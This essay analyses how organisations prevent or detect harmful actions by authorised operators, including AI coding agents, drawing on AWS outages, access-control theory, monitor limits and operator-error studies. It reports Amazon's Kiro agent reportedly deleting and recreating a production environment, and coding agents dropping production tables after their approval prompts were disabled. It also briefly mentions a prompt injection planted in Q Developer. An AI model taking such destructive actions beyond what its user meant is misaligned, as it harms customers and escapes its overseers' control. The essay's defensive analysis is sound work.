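# Preventing or detecting errors by people and AI agents with broad access to infrastructure

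## What counts as preventing an operator's error, and what counts as detecting it?

An operator is a person, script or AI agent with authority to change a live computer system by installing a new version of a program, moving data, altering settings or deleting what is no longer needed. A script is a short program that runs a fixed list of commands. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that works out its own commands as it goes. When an operator makes a mistake, the software that controls access lets it through because the operator is permitted to make the request. Organisations therefore try to stop harmful actions before they run, and to notice damage quickly and undo it. The line between prevention and detection is less clear than this suggests. A small outage at Amazon in December 2025 is a useful case for deciding where it falls, partly because the people involved disagree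 about what went wrong.

### The Cost Explorer outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other companies. Its Cost Explorer service shows customers what they are spending. In mid-December, Cost Explorer failed in one of AWS's two Regions in mainland China, which are geographically separate groups of data centres.

In February 2026, the Financial Times published an account of the failure based on four people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's summary, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning all the machines and settings on which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer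 using them, so the tools had the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon replied in a public statement that blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 Regions and prompting no customer inquiries. According to The Decoder, the company also told reporters that the involvement of AI tools was a coincidence, that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon told the trade magazine CRN that users configure what Kiro may do and that the tool requests authorisation before acting by default (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro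 Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*).

Neither side is an ideal source. The newspaper's sources are anonymous, and GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools* points out that a story about AI-caused outages is especially unwelcome to Amazon because it sells these agents to its customers. But the two accounts conflict less than the tone of the exchange suggests. They agree on how broad the engineer's permissions were, and TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that a Kiro agent had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the interruption brief but gave no duration. It also did not explain whether the engineer had approved the deletion when prompted by Kiro or had turned the prompt off.

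They disagree about the cause, and Amazon's "not AI" explanation combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, which is almost certainly right, since the permissions made the deletion possible. The second is that AI tools don't err more often than people do. A tool with no more access than its user could still be more likely to delete an environment, and The Decoder's report gives no figures on error rates.

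The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company. A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over outages in Amazon's online shop. Amazon said that AI was involved in only one of those incidents, in which an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that internal documents had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents. In Amazon's account of the shop incident, the engineer was the operator and the AI tool only gave advice, whereas in the Financial Times's account of the Kiro incident, the agent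 itself was the operator. This difference would affect a control that checks who is issuing a command, but not one that checks what the command will do.

### Deployment and access

Deploying a change means putting it into a running system. Engineers normally write and try out software in a development environment, where a failure does little harm. They may then test the change in staging, a copy that resembles the real system as closely as is practical. Production is the real system, with real customers and data. A command that deletes and rebuilds an environment is routine in development, but in production it takes the service away from its users. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, warns that test environments never exactly match production and that some defects will get through.

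Access depends on credentials and roles. A credential proves the identity of a person or program to a system. It can be a password, a key file or a token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). A role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on, such as permission to read the billing database and restart the billing servers. When Amazon refers to a misconfigured role, it means that the role included more permissions than somebody intended, and that the system then acted as configured.

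Broad permissions are those that cover many more systems or actions than the present task needs. Some are accidents, as Amazon says this one was, but many are deliberate, and the reasons are not foolish:

- Repairs are urgent. An engineer whom an alarm wakes at three in the morning may not know which of forty systems is at fault, and waiting for someone to grant access to each one prolongs the outage.
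- Nobody can list in advance every task that an operator will face, so a role that fits last year's work exactly will block some of this year's.
- Granting one wide role is less work than maintaining thirty narrow ones.

AI agents that run with their user's permissions can inherit the same broad access without anyone deciding that they should. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that the company has a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI coding tools at least weekly, so many agents may have such access. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally should not be able to run commands in production, with or without AI.

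### Error, malice and attack

An operator makes an error when it is trying to do legitimate work but takes an action that the people responsible for the system would not have wanted. Examples include mistyping a command, sending a sound command to the wrong system, and overeager actions, in which an AI agent completes a legitimate task by means that its user did not authorise. Errors differ from malice, in which an authorised operator means to do harm, and from attacks, in which an outsider gets hold of an operator's credential or tricks the operator into acting.

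The distinction matters because most terms for controls come from computer security, where attackers are the main concern. Some measures guard against both errors and attacks. Engineers at Google advise limiting the privileges even of trusted people, and they list mistakes and "fat-fingered" commands alongside stolen credentials and phishing emails. In 2025 someone planted a malicious prompt injection (text that an AI model will follow as though it were an instruction from its user) in Amazon's Q Developer extension, and AWS traced this to an "inappropriately scoped" token, according to TechTarget. By AWS's own explanations, excess permission contributed to both this attack and the Cost Explorer outage, which was not an attack.

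Other measures work differently against attackers and mistaken operators. An attacker tries to avoid notice and may erase traces, while a mistaken operator usually has no reason to hide anything, which makes detection easier. But the mistaken operator believes the action is right and will click "yes" when the system asks for confirmation. So evidence that a control stops attackers doesn't automatically apply to errors, against which the control may work better or worse.

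### Where a control can act

A harmful action passes through four moments at which something could intervene, and the Cost Explorer outage can be followed through each of them.

Someone decides what the operator is allowed to do well before the operator acts. If the engineer's role had not included permission to delete that environment, Kiro's command would have failed, whether a person or an AI agent had chosen it. Amazon's explanation of the outage concerns only this earlier decision about permissions.

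Later the operator proposes a particular action that its permissions allow. An approval gate is a point at which a person or program must allow an action before it runs. Kiro's default request for authorisation is one, and a colleague's review is another. The gate can also be automatic: AWS offers what it calls proactive controls, which check before deployment that a new resource complies with the company's rules. After the outage Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access". Its wording leaves some doubt about whether the second person reviews each change or only the grant of access, and these act at different moments. A gate also depends on people using it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to be functionally correct and only 48 percent always checked it before committing it, that is, before recording it in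 the project's shared code. (The survey came from SonarSource, which sells tools for checking code.)

Damage can still be limited once the action is running. A faulty setting can take minutes or hours to reach every server, and anything that slows or confines it reduces the blast radius, the amount of damage a single wrong action can do. The Cost Explorer failure stayed within one service and one Region. By contrast, Amazon conceded that in the March shop incident its systems had let a user error "have broader impact than it should have". That admission concerns the blast radius and offers little guidance on how to stop the error itself.

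Once an error has done damage, someone has to notice the damage and repair it. AWS's *Detective controls* gives the example of an intruder who logs in as an administrator, gets round the settings that forbid public access, and makes a storage area publicly readable. An alarm on the storage area's state would also go off if a careless employee exposed it. The 13 hours of the Cost Explorer outage include the time taken both to notice the failure and to restore the service, but the total doesn't show which took longer. The remedy would be better alarms if noticing took longer, and faster rebuilding if restoring did.

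A preventive control stops a harmful action before it takes effect, so it works when someone grants permissions or when the operator proposes the action. A detective control reveals a harmful action after it has taken effect. Recovery means returning the system and its data to a correct state after an error. AWS's *Types of security controls* lists preventative, proactive, detective and responsive controls. The first two are both preventive as defined here, and responsive controls include recovery and emergency measures such as shutting down a process.

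Automatic repair can also cause errors. AWS's *Responsive controls* gives the example of a control that corrects an unapproved action by deleting unencrypted storage areas without waiting for a person. A program with permission to delete storage is itself an operator, and it needs controls too because it can destroy good data if its rule is wrong.

### Measures that do both

The third moment, when the action is spreading, doesn't fit neatly under either definition. The standard measure there is a staged rollout, which applies a change to a small part of a system first and extends it only if nothing goes wrong. AWS's *[DL.ADS.3] Use staggered deployment and release strategies* recommends starting with a single "box", such as one server, and then moving through waves of increasing size.

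Google works through the arithmetic. Suppose that a new version of a program has a defect which makes 20 percent of requests fail. If engineers deploy it everywhere at once, 20 percent of all requests fail until they fix it. If they first send it only 5 percent of the traffic, the overall failure rate is

0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01,

or 1 percent. Assuming that noticing the fault and reversing the change take equally long either way, the staged rollout does one twentieth of the damage. For the customers in the first 5 percent this is detection: their requests have already failed. For the other 95 percent it is prevention, because the bad version never reaches them. Whether to call the measure preventive or detective depends on whose harm one is counting.

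The calculation assumes that the defect appears while the rollout is still small, which is often not the case. Google notes that performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a trial at a quiet hour would miss them. The calculation also assumes that the change can be made in stages. A new program version can run on one server in twenty first, but a command to delete an environment can't be tried on 5 percent of it unless somebody has designed the system to delete in stages. This is one reason to expect staged rollouts to help more with faulty updates than with the kind of action reported in the Kiro case.

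A preventive control can also detect errors. In AWS's Control Tower, a service for enforcing rules across a company's many accounts, a preventive control denies the forbidden action and logs the attempt, according to AWS's *How controls work*. Anyone who reads the log can see that an operator tried something forbidden, which may be the first sign of a misunderstanding or a badly written script that will cause trouble where the rule doesn't apply.

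The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), a guide for federal managers, emphasises prioritising preventive controls over detective ones. AWS calls preventive controls a first line of defence but holds that an effective strategy needs all four of its control types. There is still dispute over how much damage by authorised operators a preventive control can stop, given that the operator holds a valid permission for the action that causes it. The answer determines how much an organisation must leave to detection and recovery, and for which actions that is acceptable.

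## Can a permission system stop an authorised mistake?

A permission system works with very little information. A request arrives with an identity attached, and the system looks up whether that identity may perform that operation on that object. Written as a function, the check is

allow(operator, operation, object) = yes or no.

The purpose of the request doesn't enter into it. An authorised mistake is an error for which the function returns "yes".

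In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), one of the founding texts on access control, Saltzer and Schroeder defined an unauthorised change as one that goes against the wishes of the person who controls the information. By that definition, a deletion can be unauthorised even if it passed every permission check. They did not count features useful only for preventing mistakes as "protection", but they repeatedly cited accidents and errors among the reasons for their principles.

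### The case for prevention

The best known of those principles is least privilege, the rule that an operator holds only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for it was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error". Its strength is that nobody has to foresee the error. An engineer without access to the billing database can't damage it through a typo, a misunderstanding or a faulty script.

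Their airline example also shows the limit of this protection. A reservation agent may book seats and cancel the bookings of passengers whose names he can supply, but he may not print the full passenger list, so he can't release it by accident. He can still cancel the wrong Mr Smith's booking, because permission to do a job covers every instance of that job, including mistaken ones.

A permission can cover a single task instead of a whole job. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 (an entry in a software project's list of problems) that the work is done. The least privilege for this task is permission to open issue 745 and write in its comment box. No developer could have set that permission in advance, because it depends on a request the user has only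 just made. The permission would stop the agent from commenting on issue 754, but not from saying that the work is done when it isn't.

Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege, a lock needs two keys held by different people, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open it. This can stop a mistake that the first person is authorised to make. If the first person confuses two people named Smith, for example, the second may know which one rang up. If the first person errs once in 100 requests and the second misses one error in ten, one request in 1,000 goes wrong. That holds only if the second person's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on what caused it. If both people read the same wrong instruction, they will probably both approve the request.

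They also recommended denying access by default, and their reason helps explain how permissions become broad. When an administrator forgets to grant a permission that somebody needs, that person soon complains. Nobody complains about surplus permissions, so Amazon's engineer with "broader permissions than expected" could have worked for a long time without anyone noticing them.

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Security Policies* (1987), David Clark and David Wilson shifted attention from who may access data to what may be done to it. They argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, whereas businesses mainly need correct records. *Enforcing Well-formed and Partially-formed Transactions for Unix* (Povey, 1999) describes their model. Users can change protected data only by running certified procedures, each of which takes the data from one valid state to another. Integrity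 verification procedures test whether the data is in a valid state. Software enforces some of the rules, such as who may run which procedure, but an administrator has to certify that the procedures are correct.

The argument is an induction. If a verification procedure finds the data valid today, and every certified procedure preserves validity, then the data stay valid however many procedures people run. Take a bank's ledger, and suppose that the only procedure for moving money subtracts an amount *x* from one balance and adds the same *x* to another:

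(*a* − *x*) + (*b* + *x*) = *a* + *b*.

A clerk can't create money by typing an extra digit into a balance, because clerks can't edit balances directly. But the data is only sure to stay valid if the programs that change it were certified correctly, and certification is a person's judgement about a program. Running the verification procedure again later tests that judgement, so the model can detect errors as well as prevent them.

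A transfer to the wrong customer also leaves the sum unchanged and passes every test. Clark and Wilson addressed this by dividing duties. In purchasing, one person places the order, another records the delivery and a third approves the payment, so the company pays for goods that never came only if more than one person does something wrong. The person who records the delivery can look in the warehouse, which a computer can't do.

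### The case for repair

Saltzer and Schroeder considered the opposite approach, "compromise recording", in which a system reliably records that a loss has occurred instead of preventing every loss. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get at the papers, but only by wrecking the cabinet, so the owner will find out. They reported that computer systems rarely used the approach, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the record of it.

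That objection matters little for honest mistakes, because nobody is trying to hide them. A more important weakness here is that noticing a loss helps only if there is a remedy. In another of the paper's examples, an army that learns that the enemy has seen its tactical plan can draw up a new one. A company that learns that it has deleted the only copy of its customer records has no comparable remedy.

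Povey proposed an "optimistic" system that refuses actions on a list of dangerous ones but allows questionable actions, logs them and leaves an administrator to reverse any that turn out to be wrong. He complained that security systems weigh the risk of granting access but rarely the risk of refusing it. In his example, a user with a deadline arrives early and finds that someone has changed the printer's settings. Only the administrator may change them back, and the administrator can't be found. Povey would let the user do it. Peisert and Bishop (2010), in *Dynamic, Flexible, and Optimistic Access Control*, likewise describe too little access as in effect a denial of service to people trying to do their jobs.

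Povey's reasoning comes down to a comparison of costs. Let *p* be the chance that a questionable request is wrong, *R* the cost of the damage and repair when it is, and *B* the cost of refusing a request that was legitimate. Allowing such requests is cheaper on average when

*p* × *R* < (1 − *p*) × *B*.

If one request in 100 is wrong and each needless refusal wastes two hours of work, refusing all 100 wastes 198 hours. Allowing them is better as long as the average wrong request causes a loss of less than 198 hours. Refusing them is better when wrong requests destroy data that nobody can restore, because the loss is then enormous.

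Povey therefore combined trust in operators with a requirement that their actions be reversible. An operator may run a procedure only if an administrator has certified a second procedure that returns the data to a valid state, and the system must write everything needed for the reversal to an append-only log. A company that grants broad permissions without a tested way to reverse the actions they allow has adopted only part of this scheme.

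Povey also built a prototype called tudo, which intercepted a program's requests to the operating system and copied each file before the program changed it. The prototype could undo edits, renames and permission changes. Deleting a large directory would have meant storing a copy of everything in it, so he advised administrators to turn recovery off for deleted files and rely on ordinary backups. The prototype could not roll back messages already sent over a network.

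Reversal can also come too late. If a user accidentally loosens the permissions on the password file and the administrator restores them an hour later, the administrator can't be sure what anybody did with the file in the meantime. Povey called this lack of isolation perhaps the prototype's biggest limitation and wrote that building the prototype had taught him the wisdom of least privilege. He thought optimistic access would suit hospitals, where delay can do harm, better than accounting systems, where the risk of fraud outweighs the convenience.

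Butler Lampson, a computer scientist at Microsoft, argued more broadly in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2000) that security is expensive to set up and a nuisance to run, so people work out how little of it they can get away with. His later talk, *Retroactive Security* (2013), concludes that access control has "been a failure" and that the effort should go into dealing with breaches after they happen. He says that burglars stay out of his house because they fear jail, and that the financial system is secure mainly because banks can reverse almost any transaction. He would still keep permissions, and elsewhere calls authentication, authorisation and auditing the gold standard for security, with recovery to fix damaged data.

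Lampson was writing about break-ins, and only part of his argument applies to mistakes. Fear of jail does not restrain someone who believes he is doing his job, and it has no obvious counterpart for a script. His points about nuisance and reversal apply well, although a bank can reverse a payment only because it has kept a record of both accounts. Lampson also notes in the slides for his earlier talk that computers can do a lot of damage fast, which is a reason for caution.

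### What a monitor can enforce

Prevention requires a program between the operator and the system that can refuse requests. The computer scientist Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such programs in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered a monitor that follows a single run of a program step by step, and whose only possible action is to halt the run before a step that would break the policy. Ordinary permission checks and firewalls are monitors of this kind.

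The argument runs as follows.

1. A run is a sequence of steps, possibly without end. A policy determines which runs are acceptable.
2. The monitor follows one run, so the policy must judge each run on its own. This excludes rules that compare runs, such as a rule that what outsiders observe must not depend on secret data. To apply that rule, the monitor would have to know what outsiders would have observed if the data had been different.
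3. The monitor has no knowledge of later steps, so it can't let a violation pass in the hope that the program will make up for it. Once the steps so far break the policy, every continuation must count as breaking it too.
4. The monitor must act at some definite moment, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after a finite number of steps. "Every backup eventually finishes" fails this condition, because a backup that is late today may still finish tomorrow.

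Computer scientists call the policies that satisfy these conditions safety properties. Formally, for every unacceptable run σ there is some number *i* such that the first *i* steps of σ, followed by any continuation, also form an unacceptable run. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can't enforce any policy outside this class. A policy inside the class may still be unenforceable, because the monitor must also be able to detect the forbidden step and block it. The result doesn't cover tools that analyse or rewrite a program before it runs. The third condition doesn't apply to systems with rollback, because they can let a run go wrong for a while and then undo the steps.

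"Never delete this volume" (a volume is a unit of disk storage) is a safety property. A run violates it in a single step, the delete command that names the volume, and the monitor can halt the run just before that step. "Never delete more than five servers in an hour" is also a safety property, although the monitor has to count deletions to enforce it.

A monitor that sees only an AI agent's steps cannot enforce the rule "delete only what the user meant". An agent might delete the same volume in two runs, using the same command after the same earlier steps. In one run the user wanted the volume gone, while in the other the user wanted to keep it and the agent misunderstood. Because the steps are identical, the monitor must halt both runs or neither. This argument is simpler than Schneider's theorem and applies more widely, because it also covers a human reviewer who receives only the commands.

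The difficulty goes away if the user writes down which volumes to delete and the monitor can read the list. "Delete a volume only if it is on the list" is a safety property. The protection then depends on the list and who writes it. If the agent misreads the request and writes the list itself, its command will match the list and the monitor will allow the deletion.

### Two dropped tables

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) describes a real case that depended on this missing information. (CVE is a public catalogue of known flaws in software products, and the paper covers dangerous set-ups in which no product is faulty.) Three developers on one team had turned off the prompts for approving each of their AI coding agents' commands, because the prompts interrupted their work. The agents' environments also held credentials that gave access to production databases.

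During ordinary debugging, two of the agents ran DROP TABLE, the command that removes a table and everything in it, against production systems. Each time, they dropped a scratch table that the developer had recently made and planned to rebuild. A later review found that both actions were authorised and harmless, and the company lost no production data. But no control would have distinguished a scratch table from a critical one before the command ran, so the same command could have deleted a table of customer orders.

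Employees of Bluebear Security, which develops security technology for coding agents, wrote the position paper. The case is anonymous, outsiders cannot verify it, and the paper makes no claim about how common such cases are. It still works as an example because the difficulty would be the same even if the case were invented.

A check would have needed some fact beyond the command's form to tell the two kinds of table apart. Several candidates come to mind, none of them perfect:

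- **The table's location.** If the team keeps all scratch tables in one area of the database, a rule can allow agents to drop tables there and nowhere else. This is simple and needs no judgement, but it fails if somebody leaves valuable data in the scratch area.
- **Its creator.** A rule could let operators drop only the tables that they created. Here the developers had made the tables and the agents dropped them, so the rule would have blocked two harmless actions if the agents had had accounts of their own. In fact they used inherited credentials. If those were the developers' own, the rule would have allowed the drops, along with the deletion of any important table that the same developer had made.
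- **Its age and use.** A new table that no other program has read is probably scratch. A table that began to receive customer orders this morning is just as new, and only a record of which programs use it would show the difference.
- **A recent backup.** The developers intended to rebuild the tables, but a check can't read an intention that nobody wrote down. It can verify that a backup exists. That makes a wrong deletion reversible without showing whether it is wrong.

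Salomon and colleagues propose gathering such evidence into a "mandate": the user's instructions, work tickets, company policy, limits set for the environment and approved exceptions. The evidence may support a proposed action, contradict it or leave its status unknown, in which case the action goes to review. Neither the developers' authorisation to debug nor the agent's ability to delete a production table would establish that anyone had asked for the deletion.

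Salomon and colleagues propose a blunter remedy for the case. Agents would have read-only access to production by default, receive greater access only when a task requires it, and need a further authorisation before changing the structure of a production database. This would have delayed the two harmless deletions as well as a disastrous one, because the rule doesn't distinguish between tables. Someone who may know whether a deletion is safe has to decide. That slows the work, and the developers had already rejected such delays when they turned off the prompts. Salomon and colleagues themselves warn that badly placed approvals become "click-through theater".

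A language model could also read the user's request and judge whether the deletion fits it. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that such judgements can support firm guarantees. Requests often leave much unsaid, and a check that correctly refuses 99 percent of forbidden actions still leaves 1 percent for an attacker to exploit. That rate seems much better for preventing mistakes, since a mistaken operator isn't looking for actions the check will miss. But the check would catch fewer mistakes than the rate suggests if the checking model misread ambiguous requests in the same way as the agent.

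### Which errors are preventable in principle

A check can stop an error that is detectable from the requested action, the current state of the system and a rule stated in advance. A written record of the task can supply part of that rule. The table applies this test to typical errors.

| Error | What a check could compare | Preventable in principle? |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume that nobody may delete | The command and the rule | Yes |
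| Deleting 500 servers instead of 5 | The number of servers and a stated limit | Yes, if the limit is below 500 |
| Dropping a table that another program is using | The command and a record of current use | Yes, if the database keeps that record |
| Restarting the wrong one of two identical servers | The command and a work order that names the right server | Only with a correct work order |
| Paying the right sum to the wrong supplier | The payment and someone else's record of the order | Only with a separate record |
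| Installing a setting that fails only under next month's traffic | Nothing in the present state, unless a test can imitate that traffic | Not without such a test |
| Forgetting to renew a security certificate | There is no action to check | No, though an alarm on the expiry date can give warning |

Each "yes" in the table depends on somebody having thought of the rule before the error happened. A rule against deleting a volume will also block the deletion when the company wants to retire that volume. The state can also change between the check and the action. For example, someone may start using an idle database table just before the command runs. Povey's prototype handled this problem for certain files by checking them again after opening them and killing the program if anything had changed.

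Misdirected actions are the hardest to prevent because the command is well formed, the operator has permission and the target is of the right type. Recognising that the target is wrong requires knowledge of the task. Fixed rules therefore give an organisation less protection when misdirected actions make up a larger share of the errors by its people and AI agents.

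## What errors do human operators make?

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by how the person went wrong rather than by what broke, into slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. A control that catches one kind can be useless against another.

In a slip, the plan is sound but the person does something else. *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (Nagaraja, Oliveira et al., 2004) describes an operator who reconfigured one copy of a web server program and then started a different copy on the same machine. A lapse is a failure of memory. Three operators in the same study entered a new server in a configuration file but forgot to add its name to the last line, so the server received no customer requests.

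A mistake is a wrong plan carried out as intended. For example, some operators read a log message advising them to raise a connection limit, and they raised it without considering whether the limit was the real problem. In a violation, a person deliberately breaks a rule, usually for a reason that seems good at the time. An engineer might change production without the required review because the service is down and the reviewer is asleep.

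The boundaries are blurry. The operator who started the wrong copy may have believed it was the right one, which would make the error a mistake. Nagaraja and colleagues called every operator error a "mistake", but here the word has only Reason's narrower meaning.

In a slip or a lapse, the operator intends the right action, so showing them what is about to happen can help. Someone who meant to remove 5 servers may stop on seeing a message that the command will remove 500. A tool can also refuse extreme values. For lapses, a checklist or a script that performs every step is better, because when the operator forgets a step there may be no wrong command to display.

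Confirmation messages do little to prevent mistakes, because they describe the action the operator meant to take, even when the plan behind it is faulty. Catching a mistake requires someone who sees the problem differently, or a test of whether the changed system works. A permission system can block some violations, for example by withholding access until a second person agrees. But people will look for ways around a rule that gets in the way of ordinary work, like the developers who turned off their coding agents' approval prompts.

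### Operators under observation

Outage records rarely show what an operator was trying to do, so Nagaraja and colleagues at Rutgers University built an auction website and watched 21 volunteers run it. The site had two web servers, five application servers (which ran the program behind the pages) and one database, and simulated customers sent it 200 requests a second. The volunteers were 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two of the department's operations staff.

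The volunteers made 43 attempts at six tasks. Three were maintenance tasks: adding an application server, moving the database to a faster machine, and upgrading a web server. In the other three, the researchers introduced a fault and asked the volunteer to find and fix it. The researchers gave every volunteer written instructions and a diagram of the system, and logged each command.

The operators made 42 errors, including 24 configuration errors and 14 incorrect restarts of software. Nineteen of the 42 immediately reduced the number of requests the site could serve. Of the 14 people who added an application server, only two did so without a configuration error or needless disruption. Five shut down both web servers at once, which took the whole site offline.

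Expertise did not prevent errors. Four experts faced a failing disk in the database machine, and three had not found the fault after an average of two hours. Two saw the disk's error messages in the log and ignored them. One followed other messages and changed a setting on two application servers, which cut them off from the web servers. The study can't show whether experts make fewer errors than novices on the same work, because the experts got most of the hardest tasks.

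We also can't infer how often professionals err on systems they know well from the rate of roughly one error per run, because the volunteers were working on an unfamiliar site with no real customers. The kinds of error seem more likely than the rate to carry over to professional work.

Nagaraja and colleagues then built a safeguard against these errors. The operator takes a server out of service and works on it while it is isolated from customers. Software then sends the changed server copies of the requests a comparable live server is receiving, or replays earlier recorded ones, and compares the replies. The operator returns the server to service once its replies match closely enough.

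The researchers replayed 40 of the 42 errors from their logs to see how many this test would catch, and it caught 26. They could not reproduce the other two but assumed the test would have caught them as well, which brought the total to 28 of 42, or two thirds. They estimated that ordinary testing in a separate copy of the site would have dealt with only 17, partly because the operator must still change the live configuration afterwards and can make mistakes while doing so.

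The results were uneven:

- Of 29 errors with an immediate effect, the test caught 22, or 76 percent.
- Of 11 latent errors, which do no harm until some later event, it caught 4, or 36 percent. It caught those only when the researchers tested the new server together with the existing servers that had to send it requests.

So the test was worst at catching the errors that people would take longest to notice without it. It also missed unnecessary database restarts, because the operator hadn't produced a faulty component to test.

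In a smaller trial, seven students carried out eight tasks with the test available. They made nine errors and the test caught six. One student started an upgraded web server with its default settings. The test kept the server away from customers but didn't help him fix it, and he gave up after trying to configure it for 35 minutes. Copying all the traffic for the test also raised processor use on a live web server by 24 to 39 percent, though copying less of it could cut the increase to between 13 and 22 percent. That seems a small overhead for a test that runs only during maintenance, provided that the servers have capacity to spare.

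### Errors in real outages

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) analysed failures that customers reported to Tandem Computers, a company whose machines could keep running when a part broke. Over seven months, more than 2,000 systems produced 166 reported failures. Gray set aside recurring faults in new products and failures of disks that had no duplicate, which left 107. He attributed 42 percent of these to administration: maintenance (25 percent), operations (9 percent) and configuration (8 percent). He attributed another 25 percent to software and 18 percent to hardware.

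Gray acknowledged that the 42 percent was a rough figure. If a system failed during maintenance, he blamed the maintenance. Sometimes somebody had clearly typed the wrong command or unplugged the wrong module, but usually the evidence was circumstantial. Blaming maintenance in those cases would make the figure too high. But he also suspected that operators were less likely to report failures they had caused, which would make it too low. We can't tell from his data which bias was larger.

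Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson (2003), in *Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?*, analysed user-visible failures at three large, unnamed internet services, with 61 failures at one, 56 at another and 21 at the third. Operator error was the leading cause at two of the services, while network problems caused 76 percent of the failures at the third. Nagaraja and colleagues, summarising the same work, put the share of failures caused by operators at 19 to 36 percent.

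More than half of the operator errors at each service were configuration errors, and most arose during normal maintenance rather than while operators were repairing something else. They also often took much longer to repair than other failures. The researchers measured repair time from detection, so it excludes the time taken to notice the problem.

Their most useful finding for choosing controls is that operator errors were the leading cause of outages even though hardware and software problems caused more failures of individual components. They had 296 reports of component failures from one service and 205 from another, most of which never affected users. Operator errors led to more outages because the services were worse at tolerating them. When one of a hundred servers breaks, the other ninety-nine take over its work. But when an operator puts a wrong line into a configuration file that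 all hundred servers read, there may be no healthy server left to take over. Limiting how many servers one change can affect therefore protects against operator errors much better than spare hardware does.

### The S3 outage of February 2017

The best-known example of such an error comes from Amazon's storage service, S3, which many other AWS services and customers' websites depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017) reports that on the morning of 28 February, engineers in the Northern Virginia Region were investigating why S3's billing system was running slowly. At 9:37 an authorised team member, following an established playbook (a written procedure), ran a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. One of the inputs was wrong, and the command removed many more servers than intended.

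Those servers supported two other subsystems. The index subsystem tracks where every stored object is, and S3 can't read, list, store or delete anything without it. The placement subsystem allocates space for new objects. Both had lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart, and S3 couldn't serve requests during the restart. Reading and deleting fully recovered at 1:18 p.m., and storing at 1:54 p.m., four hours and 17 minutes after the command.

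AWS had built S3 to survive the loss of significant capacity and routinely removed servers. But it had not completely restarted either subsystem in its larger Regions for many years. S3 had grown enormously in that time, and restarting the subsystems and checking that the index was intact took longer than expected. For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its status page, because the program for updating the page depended on S3.

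In Reason's terms this looks like a slip. The engineer followed the procedure and meant to do something sensible.

AWS changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity. AWS wrote that the changes would prevent an incorrect input from causing a similar event, which is plausible for large removals. But if an engineer named the wrong three servers, the tool would still remove them as long as the subsystem had enough spare capacity. AWS also began checking its other tools for similar gaps and brought forward work to divide the index subsystem into smaller parts that it could restart faster.

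### Why estimates of human error differ

Recent figures can seem much higher than those in the older studies. ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* reports an estimate from the 2025 annual outage analysis by the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators and certifies their facilities. Uptime estimates that people play a direct or indirect role in 66 to 80 percent of serious incidents. Uptime's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) includes a chart titled "Human error contributes to most outages".

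The studies count human error differently, so their figures don't show that operators have become worse since 1985. Gray assigned each failure to one main cause, and Oppenheimer and colleagues attributed each failure to the first component that failed, counting the operator as a component. Uptime's estimate includes outages in which human error played an indirect role. According to ITdaily, power problems cause more than half of major outages, so many incidents must count as both power failures and human error. For example, a backup generator that fails to start because somebody skipped its service would count as both. Uptime also studies whole data centres, including their generators and cooling, while Oppenheimer and colleagues studied internet services.

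Whether an outage is labelled "human error" can depend on which cause someone blames. For the S3 outage, that could be the engineer, who made the first error in the chain; the tool, which let a single command remove so many servers; or the slow restart, which made the outage last four hours. AWS's summary never uses the words "human error", but CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that the outage "was due to human error, according to an Amazon Web Services statement".

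A brief description of an error may not show which kind it was. In Amazon's account of an April 2011 outage, reproduced in High Scalability's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption*, a routine network upgrade sent traffic to a low-capacity backup network instead of the second router on the main network. Amazon wrote only that the shift "was executed incorrectly". The operator may have mistyped something or misunderstood the network, and those errors would need different remedies.

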